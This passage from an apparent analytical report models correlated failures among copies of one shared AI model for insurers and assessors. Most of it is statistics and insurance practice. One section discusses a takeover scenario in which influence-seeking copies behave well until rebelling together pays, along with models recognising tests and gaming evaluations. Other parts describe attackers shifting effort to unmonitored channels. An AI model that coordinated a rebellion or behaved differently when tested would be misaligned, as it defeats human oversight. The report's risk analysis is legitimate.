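Measuring the correlation takes at least several years of records, and many more if the correlation comes from a rare shock. A year of records contains 1,000 observations of the deployments' individual faults but only one observation of whether a shared shock occurred. Splitting the year into days gives 365 observations, but each day has only about 1/365 of the yearly chance of a shock.

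### A hundred years without a shock

Suppose the common-shock model is correct, so that each year all 1,000 deployments fail together with probability 0.0505%, and otherwise each fails independently with probability 0.95%. Even if an assessor had 100 years of complete records, far more than anyone will have for an AI system, the chance that they contained no shock would be 0.999495¹⁰⁰, or 95%.

In such a record, about 9.5 deployments fail each year, and the total varies only as much as it would if failures were independent. The assessor therefore estimates a harm probability of 0.95% and a correlation of about zero. These estimates look very precise, with standard errors of about 0.03 percentage points for the harm probability and about 0.00014 for the correlation.

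The next table shows what happens when the assessor puts the estimates into the sharp bound.

| | True inputs | Typical record with no shock | Typical record with one shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of such a record | | 95% | 4.8% |
| Harm probability | 1% | 0.95% | 1.94% |
| Correlation | 0.05 | 0 | 0.51 |
| "Worst-case" chance that all 1,000 fail | 0.051% | 0.00093% | 1.0% |

If the record contains no shock, the worst-case chance calculated from it is about 1 in 107,000, but the true chance is 1 in 1,981, about 54 times higher. If the record contains one shock, the estimated correlation is ten times too high. The estimated chance that two deployments both fail is correct on average over many century-long records, but no single record gives an estimate close to the true value.

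The bound is guaranteed only when its inputs are accurate, so a bound computed from estimated inputs is only an estimate. In this example, it is too low for 95% of possible records.

Credit analysts face a similar problem. *Asset correlation estimation for inhomogeneous exposure pools* (2017) notes that common methods underestimate the correlation between borrowers' hidden scores when they estimate it from default records. The error depends more on the number of years than on the number of borrowers. Treating a mixed pool of borrowers as uniform also lowers the estimate, and a longer record does not correct this. *Estimating Default Probability and Correlation using Stan* (2024) examines how the estimates change as a record grows. For one series with a low true correlation, a substantial bias remained after 100 data points, and the confidence interval settled around the true value only when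 the record was extended to as many as 500.

### From estimates to a confidence region

A record without a shock still limits how likely shocks can be. If the yearly shock probability is π, the chance of T years without one is (1 − π)ᵀ. The 95% upper limit is the value of π that makes this chance 5%:

π = 1 − 0.05^(1/T) ≈ 3/T.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. After 100 years without a shock, the upper limit is 2.95%, or 58 times the true value in the example. After 10 years, the limit is 26%, although the approximation is rough for so short a period. Lowering the limit to the true value of 0.0505% would take about 5,900 years without a shock.

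To get a bound with a guarantee, the assessor can replace the two estimates with a confidence region, the set of all pairs of q and ρ that the record does not rule out. The assessor then computes the sharp bound for every pair in the region, not just those with the highest correlation, and reports the highest bound. If the region contains the true pair for at least 95% of possible records, the reported figure is a valid bound for at least 95% of them too.

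For the 100-year record, we can trace the region by letting the shock probability run from zero to 2.95%, ignoring the small uncertainty about the ordinary failure rate of 0.95%. At the lower end, q is 0.95% and ρ is zero. At the upper end,

q = 0.0295 + 0.9705 × 0.0095 ≈ 3.9%

ρ = 0.0295 × 0.9905 / 0.0387 ≈ 0.75.

The highest bound on the chance that all 1,000 deployments fail is 2.95%. This is far above the true 0.05%, but it does not understate the risk. The worst-case 99% VaR is all 1,000 deployments, so at that level a century of records gives no better bound than knowing nothing about dependence. The upper limit on the shock probability falls below 1% only after 299 years without a shock.

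Using only q and ρ discards some of the information in the record. No year in the record had as many as 500 failures, so the rule for shocks also limits the chance of at least 500 failures to 2.95%, without any assumption about dependence, while the highest sharp bound in the region is 5.7%.

Stellato, Van Parys and Goulart (2015), in *Multivariate Chebyshev Inequality with Estimated Mean and Variance*, also warn that using estimated moments in Chebyshev's inequality can give unreliable results. They build on a 1984 result by Saw and colleagues, which corrects the inequality for a sample of N observations. In the record without a shock, a total of 1,000 is about 323 standard deviations above the mean, so the ordinary inequality with estimated inputs would give it a chance of no more than 1 in 104,000. The corrected bound is never below 1/(N + 1), which is 1 in 101 here, because before anyone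 looks at the data, the next year is as likely as each of the 100 recorded years to be the most extreme of the 101.

An assessor must also choose the confidence level. Tasche (2011), in *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios*, reports that banks and supervisors often discuss which level to use. For 100 years without a shock, the upper limit is 0.7% at the 50% level and 6.7% at the 99.9% level. To avoid this choice, Tasche proposes a Bayesian estimate that starts by treating all probabilities as equally plausible. After 100 years without a shock, the average of the updated belief is 1/102, or about 1%. The assessor must then choose a starting belief instead of a confidence level, and that belief still largely determines the answer when the record contains no events.

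Even an upper limit on the harm probability q requires some assumption about dependence. Suppose none of the 1,000 deployments causes harm in the first year. If failures are independent, the 95% upper limit on q is 0.3%. If all the deployments always fail together, the year provides only one observation, and the limit is 95%. Knowing that the correlation is 0.05 is not enough to determine the limit, which is 3.9% in the beta model but about 0.3% in the common-shock model. *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios* finds a similar effect for loans with no recorded defaults. Allowing for correlation raises the upper limit on the default probability only moderately at the 50% and 75% confidence levels, but sixfold at the 99.9% level.

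### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Harm records are too short, so an assessor might use tests instead. Researchers can give many models thousands of questions in a day and count how often the models err on the same ones. Several studies have found strongly correlated errors, but none of them measured the correlation that the bound requires.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the answers of 349 models to 12,032 questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. On the second leaderboard, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On the first, where most questions had more options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared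 with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

This measure is calculated only over the questions that both models got wrong, while ρ depends on how many such questions there are. Suppose two models each miss 30 of 100 questions. If both miss the same 9, as independent models would on average, and give the same wrong answer to all 9, their agreement is 100% but ρ is zero. If they miss the same 30 questions but always choose different wrong answers, their agreement is zero and ρ is 1.

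Kim and colleagues also simulated a hiring market in which 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, if the firms had ranked applicants at random. The experiment directly counted how often all 20 firms rejected the same applicant, instead of inferring this from pairwise correlations. This was feasible because each firm rejected three applicants out of four. An event with a probability of 1% would require far more data.

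Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, came closer to ρ. They started from error consistency, an older measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often they would be by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If both models have the error rate q, the numerator is 2[P(both fail) − q²] and the denominator is 2q(1 − q), so error consistency equals ρ. Goel and colleagues then changed the measure to count different wrong answers as disagreement and to use the probability each model assigns to each answer. They list the ordinary correlation of errors among the alternatives that lack these features. These features are useful for studying how models resemble each other, but not for counting harm, since two customers harmed in different ways are still two harm events.

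They used the new measure to compare 130 models on two sets of difficult questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in the same group that came from other developers. Mistakes were more alike among the more capable models.

Even the exact correlation of test errors would not be the ρ of the bound, because the tests use the same questions for every model, while two deployments share a decisive input only some of the time. A test can estimate κ, the correlation when the input is shared, but not how often deployments share inputs. These studies also compare different models, whose errors should usually be less correlated than those of copies of one model.

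Test errors are also much more common than serious harms, and the correlation can change with the error rate. The Gaussian copula that matches the running example would give a correlation of about 0.19 for errors on 30% of questions, but 0.05 for harms with a probability of 1%. With a common shock, the correlation could instead rise as failures from other causes become rarer. Applying a correlation from an ordinary test to rare harms therefore requires a model of the dependence.

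In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (September 2026), Ross, So and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They averaged five responses per scenario and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between the market price and the asset's true value. They then correlated what remained for each of the 21 pairs of models. More capable pairs had higher correlations, while having the same provider made no significant difference. The variance of the remainder was 0.021 for one model, and the variance of the average remainder could not fall below 0.010 however many models traded, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5.

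That figure describes the size and direction of trades, which need not be harmful. Averaging five responses also removes some of each model's own randomness, which raises the correlation. The study's market simulations show that the correlation of actions is a poor guide to harm. In these simulations, agents running on one model traded alongside random traders. When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as their share of the market grew. When every agent read the same eight false comments in each round, the pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline by the time agents made up the whole market. The harm came from similar behaviour combined with a shared false input, and a correlation measured in ordinary scenarios would not show how often that happens.

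In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) asked whether an assessor could predict shared failures from ordinary text. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how much better two models' responses compress together than separately, since texts with common patterns compress well together. They corrected this measure for character frequency, then compared it with shared mistakes on ten separate benchmarks for all 703 pairs of models.

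Among pairs of answers in which at least one model is wrong, the study's failure measure is the share in which both models give the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes on all ten benchmarks, after controlling for capability and similarity of meaning. The average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). The failure measure was 0.167 for the fifth of pairs that wrote most similarly and 0.086 for the fifth that wrote least similarly.

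This failure measure depends on how often both models are wrong, so it is closer to ρ than a measure of agreement on joint errors alone. But it is on a different scale: if there were only one way to fail, two deployments with the running example's correlation of 0.05 would score about 0.026. The results could help a buyer choose two models that are less likely to fail together, but they do not help someone assessing 1,000 copies of one model, where there is no second model to choose.

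### Dependence in ordinary cases and in the worst cases

Even a perfectly measured average correlation may not describe the worst cases. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) tested 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges scored each response for four types of harm: bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. For each model, the researchers calculated the average correlation between the four scores, both across all prompts and across the worst 5%.

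| Model | All prompts | Worst 5% of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The correlation fell for all 11 models. Abhishek and colleagues conclude that the worst responses often result from one type of harm instead of all four together.

Part of the drop comes from choosing the worst prompts by their combined score, because selecting on a sum lowers the correlation between its parts. For example, two fair dice are independent, but among throws that total 10 or more, their correlation is −0.5. The lower one die is, the higher the other must be for the throw to qualify. Similarly, if four normally distributed scores have a pairwise correlation of 0.85, keeping the top 5% by their sum lowers it to about 0.36. The drops for gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 405B are larger than that, but the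 comparison is rough because the real scores are not normally distributed.

These correlations are between types of harm in one response, not between deployments, but they still illustrate why an average correlation is a poor guide to the worst cases. Dependence looks weaker among the worst cases in SHARP but is much stronger among them in the common-shock model. An assessor who measures the correlation in ordinary conditions could overestimate or underestimate how strongly failures depend on each other in a bad year.

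### Forecasting rare failures from tests

The harm probability of a single deployment is easier to estimate than the correlation, because a tester can repeat a query as often as needed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used repeated queries to forecast failures that never occurred during testing. For each query, they measured the probability that the model gives a harmful response, which can be above zero even if the model refuses nearly every time. They then took the ten riskiest test queries, put their probabilities on a scale where the extremes tend to fall on a straight line, and extended the line to larger numbers of queries.

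One experiment used between 100 and 1,000 test queries about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 72% of cases. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test queries.

Someone assessing deployments needs to know the chance that at least one of a year's requests causes harm. Jones and colleagues forecast this kind of quantity, which they call aggregate risk. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20. An error of that size would turn a true harm probability of 1% into an estimate of 0.05% or 20%. The worst-case chance of at least 500 failures, calculated without information about dependence, would be wrong by the same factor.

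Their experiments drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, studied what happens when a rare kind of query is missing from the test. Suppose one query in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a harmful request. A test of a million queries will probably contain no such query, but ten billion queries in real use will contain about a hundred. The line through the riskiest test queries then describes only the common kinds of query, so the forecast can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two sources of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their extremes.

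Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest risk was too low for all 11 models. To correct this, they train the model until its riskiest responses follow the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. On the toxic prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced it by a factor of 3.2. They warn that a model can learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing a secret later in its reply, and they recommend checking trained models with measurements not used in training.

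Better forecasts of this kind would improve the estimate of q, but ρ also depends on what customers send to the model. Even if testing identifies a query that makes the model fail half the time, it cannot show whether one customer or a thousand will send that query in the same year.

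## Which assumptions fail when all deployments share one model?

The sharp bound holds for every dependence structure consistent with its inputs, so sharing a model cannot invalidate it if the harm probability q, the correlation ρ and the number of deployments n are right for the coming year. But one decision or event can change these inputs for every customer of a shared model. The bound also applies only to the number of harmful deployments, and the damage they do may not be proportional to that number.

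### One update changes every deployment

If 1,000 customers all use one hosted model, an update can change q and ρ for everyone within a day or two, whereas a change to one of 1,000 separately written programs leaves the other 999 unchanged.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such an update to GPT-4o, which ChatGPT used at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy.

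Before the release, automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

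OpenAI does not report how many users were harmed, so we cannot estimate q or ρ from this case. But the case shows that the inputs to a bound calculated on Wednesday could have been wrong by Friday. The old bound can be too low if an update makes the model more harmful, or too high if the update improves the model, as most are meant to.

There is a simple repair for bad updates. Let B be the sharp bound on the chance of at least m failures in a year without a bad update, and let u be the largest plausible chance of a bad update during the year. If we assume nothing about what a bad update does, the chance of at least m failures is at most

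(1 − u)B + u.

In the running example, B is 0.21% for 500 failures. If u is 0.5%, the limit rises to 0.71%, and the worst 99% VaR rises from 233 to 325. If u is 1%, the worst 99% VaR is all 1,000 deployments, so even a perfectly accurate correlation no longer helps at the 99% level.

A provider can lower this limit by updating customers in stages, but only if faults appear before the next stage begins. The GPT-4o rollout took two days, and the problem became clear two days after it finished.

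### An attacker chooses when failures coincide

Suppose an attacker finds ways into ten deployments a year, picked at random, and uses them immediately. Each deployment's chance of harm in a given year is 1%, and the correlation between deployments is about zero. If the attacker instead saves up these ways in and uses them on 200 deployments in one year out of 20, the chance of harm is still 1%, but the correlation rises to 0.19. The sharp bound on the chance of at least 200 failures in a year was 0.027% at zero correlation, but the actual chance is now 5%, even though the model and its flaws haven't changed.

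The bound still holds if the inputs already account for such attacks. But Babbs and Johnson's description of the worst cases as pathological is no longer convincing, because the attacker may want many failures to coincide.

Would an attacker choose the shared model over an easier target? Nagaraj and Lee answer with a comparison of costs and benefits. Let d be the damage to each deployment if an attack on the shared model succeeds, v the damage from attacking a single customer instead, and C the extra cost of attacking the model, including the risk of punishment. If w is the value that the attacker places on each unit of damage, the shared model is the better target when

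n > v/d + C/(wd).

For example, let d = 1, v = 5 and C = 200. An attacker with w = 1 prefers the shared model once it has more than 205 deployments. The threshold is 2,005 for a criminal who can turn little of the damage into profit (w = 0.1) and 25 for a hostile state (w = 10). The 1,000 deployments would therefore attract the state but not the criminal.

Above the threshold, attack effort also grows with the number of deployments. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the chance of a successful attack is proportional to n until it reaches 100%. If it is 0.5% for 1,000 deployments, it is 1% for 2,000. The average number of deployments lost to attacks in the worst 1% of years then rises from 500 to 2,000, so doubling the fleet quadruples the loss. The result assumes a larger fleet costs no more to attack. A provider can offset the effect by spending more on security as it grows, which the threshold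 formula accounts for through C.

Nagaraj and Lee also argue that past incidents are a poor guide to such attacks, and that a longer record would not help. Most recorded attacks come from criminals who look for profitable and poorly defended targets. The rare attacker who wants to disrupt the whole system chooses targets differently, and that attacker determines the tail of the loss distribution. In their model, if disruptive attacks have at least a 1% chance, the 99% ES equals the full catastrophic loss, no matter what the criminals do.

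Attackers can adapt to better monitoring, so it does not remove the difficulty. Nagaraj and Lee prove that when an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, spending more on detection increases the harm done through channels that monitors cannot observe. Suppose two channels are equally productive, and quadrupling the effort put into either one doubles its harm. If detection halves the harm that a given effort does through the visible channel, the attacker moves from an even split to putting 80% of the effort into the hidden one. Harm through the hidden channel rises by 26%, although total harm falls by 21%. Detection is still worthwhile here, but harm records from before the change no longer describe the attacks that remain.

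The formula for bad updates also applies to attacks if u is the chance that an attack on the shared model succeeds. An assessor must recalculate u whenever the fleet or its defences change, because the attacker responds to both.

### Failures that spread between agents

AI agents increasingly act on each other's output. If one agent passes on a malicious instruction or a false report, the next may act on it and pass it on too. This is more likely when the agents are copies of one model, because a message that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others.

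Let β be the average number of further failures that each failure causes directly. If β is 0.8, one initial failure causes 0.8 more on average, those cause 0.64, and so on. The total is

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If β is above 1, each round is larger than the last on average, and an outbreak can continue until it runs out of agents to reach. Suppose the connections are random and a share x of a large fleet eventually fails. A given agent escapes only if none of the failed agents passes the failure to it, which has probability e^(−βx). The share that fails therefore satisfies

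x = 1 − e^(−βx).

For β = 1.5, x is about 58%. This is also the chance that a single random failure starts a large outbreak. Otherwise, the spread dies out early.

To see what a correlation measured below the threshold can miss, suppose that five failures a year arise independently among the 1,000 deployments and that β is 0.5. Each initial failure leads to an average of two failures, including itself, so about 10 deployments fail in a year and the harm probability is 1%. The correlation is only about 0.003, and the sharp bound puts the worst-case 99% VaR at about 72 failed deployments.

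Now suppose that customers connect their agents to three times as many others, which raises β to 1.5. There are still five initial failures a year, but in about 95% of years at least one of them starts a large outbreak in which nearly 600 deployments fail. The earlier correlation and bound were accurate, but only for the less connected fleet.

Nagaraj and Lee treat the distance from the threshold as a safety margin. An increase in transmission of only 25% would bring a fleet with β = 0.8 to the threshold of 1, and an attacker could try to cause that increase. An attacker can also choose where an outbreak starts. With β = 1.5, an outbreak that starts from a random agent causes about 34% of the fleet to fail on average, because many outbreaks die out, while one that starts from a well-chosen agent causes the full 58% to fail.

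One fix is to divide the fleet into isolated groups. With 20 groups of 50 and β still 1.5 inside each group, one initial failure can spread to only about 29 deployments. An attacker who can enter all 20 groups still reaches 58% of the fleet, so Nagaraj and Lee stress that the groups need separate credentials and suppliers. Blocking technical connections may not be enough either if one agent can persuade another through ordinary messages.

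If β is constant and below 1, no repair is necessary. The measured correlation already includes the small clusters, and the sharp bound holds however they arise.

### Damage that grows faster than the number of failures

A firm that fails alone can call on specialists, switch to a competitor or ask its bank for help. If 500 firms fail in the same week, they compete for the same help, and their customers may have no other firm to turn to.

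As a simple example, suppose that one failure does one unit of damage, and that each pair of failures in the same year adds another 0.02 units. The damage from s failures is then

D(s) = s + 0.02 × s(s − 1)/2.

| Failures in a year | Total damage | Damage per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| 233 | 774 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 2,995 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 10,990 | 11.0 |

The worst 99% VaR is 233 failures. If the damage function D is known and always rises with the number of failures, the worst 99% VaR for damage is D(233), or 774. An assessor who reads 233 failures as 233 units of damage understates it by a factor of more than three.

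The average damage in this example is also easy to find, because q and ρ determine the average number of failing pairs. The average damage is 15.9 units in the running example and 11.0 if failures are independent. But suppose groups of three failures also add damage, perhaps because a third failure exhausts a reserve that could handle two. The common-shock model averages about 84,000 failing groups of three per year, while the beta model averages about 10,300. Both models have the same q and ρ, so these inputs no longer determine even the average damage.

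*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could, in the worst case, cost several trillion dollars in lost economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. It compares this to the aftermath of the attacks of 11 September 2001, when terrorism insurance collapsed, construction froze and airlines grounded aircraft. The figures imply that total losses could be tens of times the direct damage, but they describe a scenario and do not estimate how steep the real damage function is.

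Sharing a model can also make damage grow more slowly than the number of failures. OpenAI corrected GPT-4o's behaviour for all users at once by restoring the earlier version, whereas unrelated faults would each need a separate diagnosis. Multiplying the number of failures by the harm from a single one may therefore overestimate the damage from a fault that the provider can quickly reverse.

### Use that grows while the bound is in force

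The running example has 1,000 deployments throughout the year. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, business spending on the most advanced AI more than quadrupled in 2025. The number of deployments may have grown at a different rate, but if it also quadrupled, with q and ρ unchanged, the worst 99% VaR would rise from 233 to 927.

This calculation assumes that use grows evenly, but customers have reason to expand it where a model seems safe. In a survey cited in the blueprint, about 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed adoption because they worried about errors. Uneven growth can raise the average correlation even if the correlation between each pair of existing deployments stays the same.

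Suppose 500 of the 1,000 deployments are in an industry with frequent small problems, which are independent. The other 500 are in a quiet industry, where a latent defect gives every pair a correlation of 0.2. Deployments in different industries are uncorrelated, and every deployment has a harm probability of 1%. A quarter of all pairs are in the quiet industry, so the average correlation is 0.05.

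The quiet industry, which has the defect, now grows to 3,500 deployments because customers see no problems there, while the other stays at 500. The quiet industry then contains about 77% of all pairs, and the average correlation rises to 0.153. The worst 99% VaR is about 1,590 deployments, compared with 927 under even growth.

The harm from a single deployment's failure can also grow, because a customer can give an agent more authority without adding a deployment. The blueprint reports that the length of the tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months, and that the most severe incidents are getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

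A contract that caps the number and size of deployments would let an assessor calculate the bound for the largest fleet permitted, but the assessor would still have to update the correlation as the mix of customers changed. The blueprint also notes that most of insurers' exposure to AI agents is hidden in existing policies, such as those for cyber risk and professional liability. Many insurers therefore do not know n even at the start of the year.

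### Copies that act on the same cue

So far, the failures have come from faults, outside attacks or the spread of errors. Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center, described a different possibility, in which many AI systems behave well until misbehaving together becomes worthwhile.

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) argues that training favours AI systems that score well, including any that seek influence for their own ends. Such a system would do its job well because people would then trust it with more. Developers therefore cannot use good behaviour to distinguish it from a system that has the intended goals. As society hands more work to AI, it may become unable to recover from what Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". Influence-seeking systems would then have less reason to cooperate. He expected the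 failure to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few systems fail and the disruption causes others to fail too. Some of these would fail simply because conditions no longer resembled their training.

A later talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* (Christiano, 2023), explained why the failures might be simultaneous. A system that rebels alone will lose, because people and other AI systems will stop it, so rebelling makes sense only if enough others do the same. This creates two stable situations, one where all the systems cooperate and one where they all rebel, and a shock could move them from the first to the second. Christiano compared this to a human revolt or coup. He thought such outcomes fairly plausible, with a probability in the tens of percent, but not very likely.

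Copies of one model could make this kind of coordination easier. Suppose a rebellion needs at least 600 of 1,000 agents, and each agent has a 50% chance of joining. If they decide independently, the chance that at least 600 join is about one in seven billion. If they are identical copies that see the same public event and respond to it in the same way, there is a 50% chance that all 1,000 join, even if they exchange no messages. In practice, different instructions and information would make the copies less alike. The example also assumes that they have a reason to rebel.

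If the argument is right, a correlation measured while rebellion is impossible does not predict what happens once rebellion is possible, and the bound is then far too low.

In comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Richard Ngo objected that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe and so would have reason to police each other. Ngo compared the scenario to every world leader launching a coup at the same time, which would be disastrous but is unlikely without strong coordination. Wei Dai replied that many Chinese military commanders became warlords in the same period without such coordination. On this view, today's leaders don't launch coups because most of them would gain nothing. Ngo later reread the post, found it too vague about what the systems would do and how well they would need to cooperate, and gave the scenario less credence.

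The economist Robin Hanson objected on different grounds in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He treated the problem as one of hiring an agent whose interests differ from one's own. Economists have studied this problem extensively and typically find only modest losses, even though they usually assume perfectly rational agents. Hanson expected losses to grow roughly in proportion to the work that agents do, not to become catastrophic as agents become more capable. This is a good reply to the claim that intelligence alone makes agents dangerous, but it is weaker against identical copies, because Hanson lists easier coordination between agents among the factors that make the problem harder.

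In a lecture reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Christiano said that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants. If so, good test results are weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, but this adjustment does not show that the systems share an aim.

When all the agents in market simulations by Ross and colleagues read the same false comments, the share of orders that pushed the price towards its true value fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents were misled and did not rebel, so the experiment shows that a common cue can make copies behave alike without a shared aim, but it doesn't support the claim about motives.

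Christiano has become more worried. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him in November 2026 saying that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". This is a considered forecast from a leading researcher, but it does not measure how copies of a model behave when they could succeed together.

Years without a rebellion also wouldn't settle whether the systems are safe. In the 2023 talk, Christiano expected laboratory experiments to give clear warning if the danger was real. But he warned that training systems not to repeat the small failures developers catch may teach them to avoid only failures that people can detect and correct.

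An assessor can still use the formula for bad updates, with u as the yearly chance that the copies act together. If u is 0.1%, the upper limit on the chance that all 1,000 deployments fail rises from 0.051% to 0.15%. But the assessor can't estimate u from records of ordinary years, and someone persuaded by Christiano would choose a much higher value than someone persuaded by Hanson.

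## What would an insurer or safety assessor need beyond pairwise correlations?

Insurers worry less about one very large AI claim than about thousands of claims with the same cause. Kevin Kalinich, who works on emerging risks at the insurance broker Aon, made this comparison in the Financial Times in November 2025. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports his view that the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) quotes him as saying that insurers can't afford "a mistake that ends up as 1,000 or 10,000 losses". A thousand losses of $400,000 would also total $400 million, but an insurer that treated the 1,000 deployments of the running example as independent would have reserved for about 18 claims.

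Kalinich (2025) had given the reasoning, without the numbers, a few months earlier in *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich*, when he told a US Senate subcommittee that traditional insurance relies on uncorrelated risks. He was talking about economic upheaval from AI, not about a fault in a shared model.

*Smart Systems, Blind Spots*, a March 2026 report by Hill and Pocock from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, describes that case directly. The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks* quotes the report's warning that a critical flaw in one popular model could trigger claims from thousands of unrelated policyholders at once. Testudo, which helped produce the report, sells AI liability cover and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Neither warning includes a probability, which an insurer needs to set a price.

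### Exclusions, limits and catastrophe models

So far, many insurers have responded by seeking permission to remove cover. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued exclusions for generative AI effective January 2026. The broadest, which *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* (Big "I", an association of insurance agents) describes as optional, removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A narrower form, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes product liability cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. These exclusions apply equally to one customer's faulty chatbot and to a fault that reaches every customer, although only the second is an accumulation risk.

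CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April. W. R. Berkley's proposed wording covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG obtained the option of an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

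Specialist insurers sell AI cover with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer, but these limits don't cap insurers' total loss from a single event. If 1,000 customers with $25 million policies all claimed in full after one event, insurers would owe $25 billion. With 10,000 such customers, they would owe $250 billion. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions, though with difficulty. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurance capacity.

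The blueprint calls exclusions and low limits "blunt (but effective)". It recommends that insurers keep excluding failures of upstream model providers until they can price them, and that they build catastrophe models like those for hurricanes and cyberattacks in the meantime. For each scenario, insurers should define the event and describe how losses spread between policyholders. They should also estimate the probable maximum loss, the losses expected once in 100 or 250 years, and the level at which reinsurance starts to pay. The blueprint also recommends mapping how many deployments depend on the same models, cloud services, tools and data sources.

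A once-in-100-years loss is a 99% VaR, and a once-in-250-years loss is a 99.6% VaR. In the running example, the 99.6% VaR is 19 with the common shock, but could be as high as 364 for other dependence structures with the same harm probability and correlation. The shock happens about once in 1,981 years, which is too rare to affect the loss at either return period the blueprint names. A scenario therefore needs to state the probability of the shock itself.

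Gallagher Re warned in June 2026 that existing evaluations of AI models do not assess whether failures of a popular model would be correlated across insured customers, Global Reinsurance reports.

### Which further facts narrow the bound most?

The next table ranks additional facts by how much they lower the limit on the chance of at least 500 failures in the running example. Every row except the last also uses the 1% harm probability and the correlation of 0.05.

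| Additional fact | Limit on the chance of at least 500 failures | Limit on the 99% VaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.21% | 233 |
| The distribution of the total has a single peak | 0.093% | 158 |
| Three given deployments all fail with probability 0.051% | 0.057% | 41 |
| Three given deployments all fail with probability 0.0062% | 0.028% | 173 |
| A known cause explains nearly all the variation | 0.005% | 105 |
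| Twenty equal groups are independent of each other | Below 10⁻¹⁴ | 105 |

The ranking depends on the question. For the 99% VaR, the third row is the most informative by far.

A distribution has a single peak if its probabilities rise to one most likely total and fall from there. If the total number of failures has such a distribution, the one-sided Vysochanskij–Petunin inequality lowers Cantelli's limit to four-ninths of its value for totals well above the mean. The worst case for the 99% VaR then has 6 or 7 failures in about 97% of years. In the other 3%, the total is spread evenly up to about 234.

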